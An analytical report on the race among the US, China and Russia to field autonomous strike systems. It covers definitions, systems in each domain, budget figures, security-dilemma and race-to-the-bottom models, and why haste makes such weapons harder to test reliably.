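# The race among major powers to field autonomous strike systems: incidents, misreading and arms control

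## What autonomous strike systems are and who is fielding them

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some of these weapons only intercept incoming fire, such as the automatic guns that warships have carried against missiles since the 1980s. An autonomous strike system goes out to find and attack targets. It might be a drone that searches a stretch of front line for vehicles, or a boat that looks for enemy ships, and nobody approves the particular target before the weapon hits it. The United States, China and Russia are working towards such weapons for use in the air, on land, at sea and underwater. The three countries have no shared rules for what happens when one country's machines encounter another's. The fear is that a malfunction or a misread manoeuvre could start a fight that no government intended.

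### What counts as one

The core of the definition is fairly settled. The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition to that directive. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), on the law of armed conflict, presents a nearly identical definition as the predominant view.

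People often confuse two other technologies with these weapons. In a remotely piloted system, a person steers an uncrewed craft and fires its weapons from a distance. Most of the drones in the news are of this kind. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to people but fires nothing itself. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an intelligence official's figures that image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model, Claude, raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war. These figures are evidence about how fast people can choose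 targets with the help of software, and we can learn very little from them about weapons that choose their own targets.

Militaries say a person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out, and "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. A remotely piloted system always has someone in the loop, while an autonomous weapon system has someone on the loop or no one at all.

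Governments took much longer than scholars to agree on a common text. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the UN's convention on conventional weapons adopted, by consensus, a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and technical components operating together that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The chair called this a working characterisation and, according to the UN transcript of the session, stated that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. The group had considered and rejected wording based on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. So a drone that can pick its own targets falls under the text even if its owner built it for something else.

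The chair drew a second distinction that is important in practice, between a specific group of targets and a category of targets. If the people planning an attack identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the group of targets themselves. If they instead give the weapon a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave it to find and choose among whatever fits, the system stays within the characterisation.

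The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the wording will hold. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he points out that earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which tied each part to the working of the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from hour to hour. On a literal reading, Sari says, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can supply data to one. This blurs the line between weapons and AI decision-support systems, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had judged a previous draft would exclude. The sensible test is whether a person stands between the software's output and the shot, so a target-finding program that supports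 human decisions becomes part of a weapon if it is wired straight to a launcher.

### Why autonomy is a matter of degree

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, argue that autonomy is a matter of degree rather than something a weapon either has or lacks. For them, the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends partly on the technology and partly on how people use it. They make this argument in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026.

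During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges people had chosen as targets. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could, and neither needs anything like today's language models. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that such models would add much to a weapon at present, and expect them to greatly increase the testing it needs. A weapon has to run narrow, tightly bounded software on board.

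A commander could send a drone programmed to recognise tanks over a field for five minutes, just after scouts have counted nine enemy tanks there and nothing else. The commander could also send the same drone over a town for an hour, out of radio contact, with orders to attack any tank it finds. The drone has far more discretion on the second mission because it searches a larger, more cluttered area for longer and nobody can call it back. An outside observer who photographed the drone on its launcher could not tell which mission it was about to fly, which seriously complicates efforts to limit these weapons or read a rival's intentions.

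Horowitz and Kahn attribute the public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 partly to a difference over terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the department's own category is "autonomous weapon systems", which is defined differently. They also say that three stages of a military operation should be kept separate. Leaders decide to start the operation, staff work out what to strike, perhaps with decision-support software, and operators use particular weapons. A weapon's autonomy is relevant only at the last stage.

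### The machines, by domain

Physics explains much of the difference between air, sea and land systems. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so operators cannot steer a submerged craft by radio from a distance. In the air a radio link works until an enemy jams it. On the ground the link may hold, but the vehicle has to get round ditches, rubble and walls that a drone flies over.

The three powers have gone furthest in the air. The United States has the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, a cheap drone that destroys itself on its target. A drone of this type ordinarily flies to coordinates that people chose before launch. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* reports that the military has picked Shield AI to add its Hivemind software to LUCAS. Shield AI advertises that Hivemind can fly an aircraft without satellite navigation, communications or a remote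 pilot, but this claim is about flying, not choosing targets. The collaborative combat aircraft is a more expensive uncrewed jet meant to accompany crewed fighters. When Anduril's version, the YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025, the company said that software had handled the controls while a person supervised from the ground. US Air Force officials have said that people will still decide whether to use its weapons.

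In November 2025, China's air force released footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying in formation with a crewed J-20 fighter. The drone must do much of its own flying to hold such a formation. China has not disclosed whether a person or software would select its targets.

Russia's V2U comes closest to the full definition. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that this small attack drone searches for and selects targets by itself, using a computer built around an Nvidia module. People choose where to send it and launch it. The account comes from Russia's enemy, which had wreckage to examine, so it is better evidence of the drone's components than of its performance.

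**Sea surface.** In 2021 the US Navy fired an SM-6 missile from the *Ranger*, a converted commercial vessel that can sail long distances with little help from a crew, though people ordered the launch. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, China's state shipbuilder displayed a 58-metre uncrewed trimaran called the Killer Whale, which it said could fight aircraft, ships and submarines. That description leaves open how much of the fighting a person ashore would direct. Russia's defence ministry said in August 2025 that one of its uncrewed boats had sunk a Ukrainian naval vessel, the *Simferopol*, at the mouth of the Danube, but it did not name the type of boat. A pilot with a camera and a working link could carry out such an attack without any autonomy on the boat.

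**Undersea.** The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is a diesel-electric craft about as long as a small submarine. It can travel for long periods without a crew and is designed to lay mines. It has to navigate alone, but people decide where the mines go. China showed a very large uncrewed submersible, the AJX002, at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. There is no public account of its weapons or of what it may do without orders. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a nuclear warhead, which President Vladimir Putin said Russia had tested in October 2025. It would cross an ocean by itself, but people would have set its target before launch, so it has less discretion over targets than a V2U drone searching a field.

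Autonomy lags on land. The US Army shelved its Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed light tank, in 2025. China paraded four-legged "robot wolves" the same year, some with rifles on their backs. Chinese state media have shown them moving over rough ground alongside infantry, but how soldiers and robots divide the task of shooting is not public. Russia's Uran-9, a small tracked vehicle with a cannon and missiles, is remotely piloted, and its trials in Syria went badly when operators lost contact with it.

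Most of these machines move by themselves, but either a person chooses the target or their owners have not said who does. That is much less autonomy than the phrase "killer robots" suggests, but a later software change could let the craft choose its own targets without any visible change to it.

### How far autonomy has come

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far, but most of the drones flown there are not autonomous. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports that Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using the view from an onboard camera. Many now carry some AI to improve the odds of a hit, but most are only as effective as their pilots. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that both armies use AI to recognise targets, navigate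 and guide drones onto their targets. She calls these drones semi-autonomous and says the fully autonomous battlefield has not yet arrived, though she thinks one with hundreds or thousands of drones is plausible within a few years.

Jamming pushes both sides toward autonomy. Electronic warfare can block satellite navigation and cut the link between drone and pilot, and a drone that needs neither would be very hard to stop by those means. But a growing number of drones in Ukraine use a cheap alternative, a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which jammers can't disrupt and which keeps a person in the loop. So battlefield pressure doesn't automatically lead to autonomy, because armies under fire will adopt whichever fix works at the time.

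Steckler finds that US drone autonomy is improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement", mostly for technical reasons. A drone must tell a wrecked vehicle from a working one, a soldier from a civilian, and a friend from an enemy. Image-recognition models handle set categories of equipment reasonably well, but the top models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene are too slow for the battlefield. Camera navigation fails in poor visibility, and adding other kinds of sensors to compensate increases weight and drains power. A large aircraft can carry all this equipment, but the small expendable drones that armies want by the million can't.

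Steckler compares the problem to driverless taxis. Waymo's cars run on validated roads and have room for bulky sensors and big batteries, yet the company still employs people to advise them remotely when they get stuck. A war zone is harder to operate in than a city, and an enemy there is trying to fool the machine.

Steckler defines an autonomous drone as one that can navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without human control. The Pentagon and Geneva definitions require much less. A crude drone that flies to a map square and dives at the first thing resembling a truck would not meet Steckler's definition, but it would be an autonomous weapon system under the other two. It might also be more dangerous in a crisis than one that meets Steckler's. Steckler's study is therefore good evidence that capable robot forces are not about to replace pilots, but much weaker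 evidence that simple, error-prone autonomous weapons are far away.

### The money

The number most often quoted for the American effort is $54.6 billion. It needs some unpacking, because most of it may never arrive.

The Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to counter China by fielding thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose). Task & Purpose reported that the department asked for $500 million for it in fiscal 2025. According to Defense One, the drones had persistent technical faults, fitted poorly with existing command systems, and cost too much to build in the numbers needed. Some systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Replicator also never obtained software that could direct large swarms of different drones. A swarm is a group of uncrewed craft that coordinate with one another without a person directing each one. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded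 Replicator into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reported that the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the group as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and the software for coordinating them. It does not make weapons itself, and the armed services run many of the resulting programmes. A lot of the money requested would go on remotely piloted craft rather than weapons that select their own targets. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, operations, maintenance and training.

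Defense One reported that only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion or so, about 98 percent of the total, depended on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the annual spending bills. Reconciliation would also have given the group up to five years to spend the money, but there was a risk that Congress would never pass the bill.

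Congress hasn't been keen on the request. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators on the spending committee were already doubtful in June. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that none of the congressional spending bills counted on reconciliation money, and it lists the whole $54.6 billion among the losses if the reconciliation bill fails. The House version gives DAWG $1 billion (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*). The Senate's November draft has an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the services (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Even if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion, the total is about 7 percent of the request.

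In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation funds for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). A month later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026), though he left room for a smaller bill. If reconciliation fails, the Pentagon could trade away some of its most sophisticated weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (Freedberg, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026).

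The $54.6 billion shows what the Pentagon wants to spend, and rivals will read it that way whatever Congress does. Unless Congress revives a reconciliation bill, the group will probably get between $1 billion and $4 billion for 2027, which would still be at least four times what it had in 2026.

No comparable figure is available for China or Russia. China publishes a headline defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) for 2025, with no line for uncrewed or autonomous weapons. Russia planned to spend 13.5 trillion roubles on national defence that year and keeps much of the detail secret. Output is a better guide than budgets. Steckler puts Russia's drone production at millions a year. China's strength lies largely in civilian industry, which defence budgets don't cover. Steckler finds that the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce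 autonomous drones, and that these don't yet exist. Chinese planners looking at the size of the US budget request and American planners looking at China's factories each have grounds to think the other country is ahead.

### What the rivals have not agreed

Militaries are fielding autonomous strike systems without coordinating their doctrines, the official statements of how each will use its forces, including what it delegates to machines. Rivals could coordinate without adopting the same doctrine, as long as each knew enough about the other's to predict what its machines would do. Three agreements needed for this are missing.

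Rival militaries can't easily tell what each other's autonomous weapons are permitted to do. US policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, which leaves commanders wide latitude. A Chinese captain who meets an uncrewed American boat can't tell from that policy whether the boat may return fire without human approval, and the American side knows no more about a Chinese boat. Militaries are also still working out what their own machines may do. Defense One notes that the US joint force has no established doctrine for swarm warfare, and argues that a person cannot approve each attack when thousands of machines are in action at once.

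Another gap is how the machines behave when they meet. Suppose two navies send uncrewed patrol boats into a disputed strait. One boat is set to approach within 200 metres of any unknown vessel to identify it, and the other is set to stay 500 metres from all vessels. If both work as programmed, the first will chase the second. One headquarters will see its boat being hunted, and the other will see a suspicious craft fleeing. Two human captains would probably have slowed down and radioed each other.

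The last question is how a government should regard an attack on a machine. When a state shoots down a crewed aircraft, people die, and everyone understands roughly how serious that is. Sinking an uncrewed boat could be seen as vandalism, a fair response to trespass, or an armed attack on a navy. If the side that sinks it considers the act minor and the owner considers it an act of war, each will be outraged by the other's next move.

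The argument that this race leads to war has several steps, any of which could be false, and if one is, the later steps do not follow. Each government sees its rivals building autonomous strike systems, cannot tell how far they have got, and fields its own early to avoid falling behind. Haste cuts into testing, so the systems are less reliable. As more of them operate in the same straits and airspace, there are more incidents, meaning unplanned or unauthorised contacts between rival forces such as a collision, a seizure or a mistaken attack. The side affected has to guess whether the other side ordered the act or a machine malfunctioned, with no agreed rules to help, and it may guess wrong. It retaliates, the other side responds, and the local clash escalates.

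## Why rival militaries field them early

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure, even if nobody wants a war. If a government builds a bigger navy to protect its merchant ships, other coastal states have to consider what that navy could do to their ports and trade, and some will build more warships in reply. The first government may end up less safe than when it started. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) traced the problem to the lack of any authority above states.

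One of Jervis's examples is a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo argued that Britain should build a line there, because it would be much worse off if only Russia built one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to stay where it was. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned that neither side might build, which would have saved both the money.

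### What a rival cannot see

Jervis thought the security dilemma would nearly disappear if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Peaceful states could then recognise each other by what they bought. They would also get some warning of aggression, because an attacker would need time to build offensive weapons. A line of forts is the clearest example of a defensive weapon, since it can't be used to invade another country. Most weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles look defensive.

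Autonomy is hard for rivals to detect because a software change can add it with no visible sign. Altmann and Sauer (2017) observe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that whether a weapon is autonomous may come down to a checkbox on an operator's screen. They doubt that any state would let others inspect its weapons' software. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Software that picks targets well takes years to write, but once a military has it, rivals may get no warning before that military starts using it.

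A Chinese naval planner with satellite photographs of forty uncrewed American boats would have to guess whether a person approves each shot. If the planner wrongly assumed that someone does, Chinese boats that waited for an operator's approval would lose fights by a few seconds. If the planner wrongly assumed that nobody does, China would have paid for a capability it didn't need. Wasting money would seem much better than losing a battle, so the planner would recommend that China's boats be able to fire by themselves. An American planner looking at photographs of Chinese boats would reason the same way.

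In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as electronic warfare. But Altmann and Sauer report that he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. A Chinese or Russian reader could fairly conclude that the US commitment would last only until Washington suspected a rival of letting machines make such decisions.

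*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI in general is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can reach very different conclusions about which of them is ahead. The problem is narrower for autonomous strike systems, because governments can count many of the craft by satellite and only the software stays hidden.

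This uncertainty matters more when a wrong guess would do more damage. Jervis argued that a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, and need not react to every ambiguous sign. The United States, China and Russia are large, nuclear-armed countries that would survive losing a fight between patrol boats, so as states they have plenty of room to wait. A commander in the Taiwan Strait has much less, because a fleet could lose a decisive battle in an afternoon. The pressure to field early is therefore likely to be strongest where forces already operate close together.

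### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two rival militaries each have a new autonomous strike system and must choose between testing it fully and rushing it into service. Each gets a score for how secure the outcome leaves it. If both test, each gets 3. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1, because it has a weapon in service that its rival lacks. If both rush, neither gains an advantage and both have poorly tested weapons, so each gets 2. In the table, the first number in each pair is our side's score.

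| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **We test fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We rush** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A military scores one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. So both rush and get 2, although both would get 3 if both tested, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a military certain that its rival would test would do better by rushing.

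Now suppose the rushed weapon hits the wrong vessels, including some of its owner's, and commanders stop relying on it. The score for rushing alone falls to 2.5, and the other scores stay the same.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **We test fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **We rush** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival tests, we do better by testing too (3 against 2.5). If the rival rushes, we do better by rushing (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis uses. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays in position, but each may run off after a rabbit if he suspects the others will. Neither military has a reason to change course once both expect restraint, but unfortunately the same is true once both expect haste.

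If *p* is the chance that the rival tests, testing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and rushing has an expected payoff of 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Testing is therefore better only if a military is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will test too. If the weapon were so bad that rushing against a rusher had a payoff below 1, testing would be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

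In the assurance game, the remedy is evidence that the other side is really testing. Jervis thought inspections could help when each side is ready to cooperate if the other does. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) suggests expensive signals, such as spending on test facilities and safety research, which a military planning to skip its tests would be less likely to pay for. A military can also make itself harder to exploit. If good defences raised the payoff for testing alone from 1 to 1.5, it would need to be only 50 percent confident that its rival would test, instead of 67 percent.

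None of this helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival gains by rushing whatever it believes. There the payoffs have to change, which would take a penalty for rushing worth more than one point. Sanctions might serve, or the loss of another agreement the rival values. But the rush has to be detected before it can be penalized, and that is difficult because the software is hidden. An agreement designed to reassure is therefore much easier to build than one that has to punish, so negotiators need to know which game they are in.

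That depends on how bad a rushed weapon is, and on how bad officials think it is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that militaries want their systems to work, and that a system with large safety flaws by definition doesn't work well. He notes that fear of being unable to validate AI in critical systems has been a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. This points towards the assurance game. But Horowitz is writing about nuclear forces, and he says that trust matters much more there than in the testing of ordinary weapons. A commander with a thousand cheap drones can tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a missile-warning system.

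Horowitz also describes a cycle in which people overrate a new technology at first and often underrate it once it has improved. If he is right, governments are most likely to misjudge the game at the start. They expect a payoff of 4 from rushing alone when the real payoff is 2.5, so they act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when restraint would have served them better.

In an order to integrate AI into various military systems, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, wrote that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between humans and AI, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The order covers military AI in general, so it doesn't prove that any particular weapon will skip its tests, but a planner in Beijing who reads it will find it harder to be two-thirds confident that the Americans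 are testing fully. American planners have doubts about their rivals too. Scharre quotes the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, as expecting Russia and China to field systems with less rigorous testing than comparable American ones.

### A race with a finish line

So far haste has been a yes-or-no choice between two players. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which any number of teams choose how much safety to give up. They had in mind a race to build the first transformative AI, but say the model can apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

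Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking fewer precautions improves a team's chances. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to its rivals, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

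When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e* × *s*, where *e* is the difference enmity makes and *s* is the chance that the project succeeds. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero at full safety.

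The choices change when teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut the most, because it is their only hope of winning. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts just enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. A leader with a lead of *Δ* chooses safety of *Δ*/*e*, so a close race is a dangerous one. With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

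| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, full enmity (*e* = 1)** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, full enmity** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, half enmity** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rival teams and more hostility between them generally make the race more dangerous. But extra teams make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high *μ*). In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Making capability matter more also lowers the danger.

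Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that total ignorance is the safest condition, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to gamble. But more knowledge does not always increase the risk. With two teams at half enmity, the risk is 56 percent when knowledge is private and 42 percent when it is open.

Jervis's advice to inspect need not conflict with this result, because it concerns a different kind of knowledge. Teams in the model learn about each other's capability, but they cannot see how careful a rival is being and respond to it, as they could by inspecting its testing. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, since an observer at a weapons trial learns both how thoroughly the owner tests and how well the weapon performs. Sharing test procedures while keeping performance figures secret would give a rival most of the reassurance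 without revealing how far behind it is.

### Weapons that have no finish line

The model fits these weapons only partly, because no one wins at a definite moment. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They add that if powerful AI doesn't let its first owner dominate everyone else, the losers may catch up in time. A military that fields an autonomous drone in 2027 has an advantage until its rival fields one or finds a way to jam, blind or shoot down the first. Altmann and Sauer expect such leads to be short because the autonomy comes from software, which is easy to copy and vulnerable to theft.

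The war in Ukraine is an example of this competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since updated) reports that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners in March 2026 to train AI models for drones and other combat systems. Its defence minister said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle", which implies that the cycles will continue. Ukraine's stated policy still keeps final decisions under human control. Wars like this one also speed up competition among countries that aren't fighting in them. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think smaller wars probably accelerate military competition in AI, because they show what works and spread it to others.

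The model's definition of disaster is also too broad. In it, a failure by the winner ruins everyone, whereas a faulty drone mostly harms its owner and whoever it hits by mistake. A rival may even be pleased, which gives it less reason to skimp on safety to get ahead. The exception is a fault that starts a war, which would harm both sides.

Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two militaries play that game every year, and each will answer a rush by rushing in every year that follows. A military that rushes first gains one point this year (4 instead of 3) but loses one in each later year (2 instead of 3). Restraint is the better policy for any military that values a point next year at least half as much as a point now. Jervis argued more generally that breaking a large bargain into small steps lets each side check on the other before taking the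 next step, and limits what it can lose if the other cheats.

But the calculation assumes that each side notices when the other rushes. If a side has only a one-in-four chance of noticing each year, a point next year has to be worth at least 80 percent of a point now for restraint to be worthwhile. If it has no chance of noticing, the other side always does better by rushing. So when software is hidden, playing again loses much of its benefit unless the two sides can check each other's testing.

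A winner-takes-all race could still break out for a while. If leaders in Washington or Beijing came to expect a war over Taiwan by a certain year, the weapons in service by then would matter far more than any fielded later. The same would be true if one side thought it was about to field swarms that the other couldn't counter for several years. The percentages in the table are not estimates of the real chance of an accident with these weapons. But the effects of enmity and of a narrow lead probably do carry over to the real race, and they would be strongest when leaders see a deadline coming.

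### Whether to call it an arms race

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, driven by competition between them. The countries must also have roughly comparable power and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

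The United States and China arguably meet the conditions on power and policy, but Scharre found that spending fell far short. One estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of a Pentagon budget of over $700 billion. He also objected that AI isn't a weapon and has more in common with electricity. This is a good objection to the phrase "AI arms race", but a weaker one against a race in autonomous strike systems, which are weapons.

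The 2027 US budget request weakens the spending argument but doesn't overturn it. The administration sought $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, a little under 4 percent of its total request and more than five times the share Scharre cited. However, the two figures cover different things, since the later one includes many remotely piloted craft, and Congress looks likely to provide only a small part of the money requested.

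Wallace's test concerns total military spending. US spending would grow by 6 or 7 percent a year between 2020, when it was $700 billion, and 2027, for which the Senate's bill provides $1.1 trillion. Inflation accounts for more than half of that growth. Adding the $350 billion package that Congress has not passed would bring the rate to about 11 percent before inflation, and would push growth in the final year alone well past Wallace's threshold. China's published defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year. Russia's spending has risen much faster, but mainly because it is fighting a war in Ukraine. By Wallace's definition, this is still not an arms race, but the request shows that the US administration was willing to spend at arms-race rates for at least a year.

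Spending is a better test for an arms race in battleships than for one in drones. A navy couldn't double its battleships without everyone noticing the increase in its budget, but an army can buy thousands of cheap drones for the price of a few aircraft, and can make existing craft more autonomous by changing their software. Scharre acknowledges that some scholars also count rapid growth in forces as an arms race. He accepts a looser sense of the term too, borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey keep getting faster and neither gains on the other. He thinks militaries could fall into this kind of race in speed, handing more and more decisions to machines to keep up. This looser sense describes the danger from autonomous strike systems better than any budget figure.

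*AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story. Scharre wants governments to stop talking about an arms race because a rival that believes there is one has more reason to skip its tests. Jervis saw the same problem in the stag hunt, where a hunter who says he doubts the others makes them more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave first.

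### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* seemed to show that disputes are more likely to become wars when an arms race comes first. It covered 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent), a very large difference for this kind of research.

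The link Wallace found between arms races and war didn't hold up well. He had split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so those two wars supplied much of his evidence. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined the connected disputes and measured military build-ups in a different way. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in the data came without such a build-up.

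In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the link between arms races and war depended heavily on an existing rivalry, meaning a history of repeated conflict between the two states. This makes sense because rivals have more reason to arm and to fight, and a build-up confirms what each already suspects. Rivalry also makes it hard to tell whether an arms race caused a war, since some governments arm because they expect a war that would have come anyway.

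These studies suggest that a military build-up between long-standing rivals, such as the United States and Russia or the United States and China, is more alarming than the same build-up between countries with no quarrel. They measure whole military budgets, mostly from before computers, so they can't show whether autonomous weapons are more dangerous than other kinds. Restraint on autonomous weapons would make some accidents less likely, but it wouldn't resolve the dispute between China and the United States over Taiwan.

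## How haste lowers reliability

Haste makes a real weapon worse only if the weapon has a fault that a test would have exposed, and the military dropped or shortened that test to save time. In the race models, it is simply an assumption that a military that rushes gets a worse weapon.

### Why these weapons are hard to test

An autonomous strike system is harder to test than an ordinary missile. Missile testers mostly need to know whether the missile flies to its aim point and explodes there, and engineers can list what might prevent that, such as heat, wind or a bad weld, and try each in turn. An autonomous system also has to decide what counts as a target, and nobody can list everything it might encounter. An autonomous boat built to find enemy patrol craft will come across fishing boats with tall radar masts, ferries carrying soldiers, and patrol craft towing a yacht to safety. Testers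 can stage a few hundred such scenes, but they don't know what share of the possible scenes these cover.

Developers can't test for some of the most important conditions before a war starts, because rival militaries hide their best jammers and decoys in peacetime. Missile designers have always had this problem, but a decoy that fools a missile usually just makes it miss, while one that fools target-selection software can send the weapon after somebody else.

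The software in a drone at war may also change every few weeks, whereas a missile in storage stays much the same as when its makers tested it. Retraining an image-recognition program can change its behaviour in unintended ways, so a version that is better at spotting tanks in snow may be worse at telling buses from army trucks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says US policy requires an autonomous weapon to be tested again after any change to how it operates, including changes that come from machine learning.

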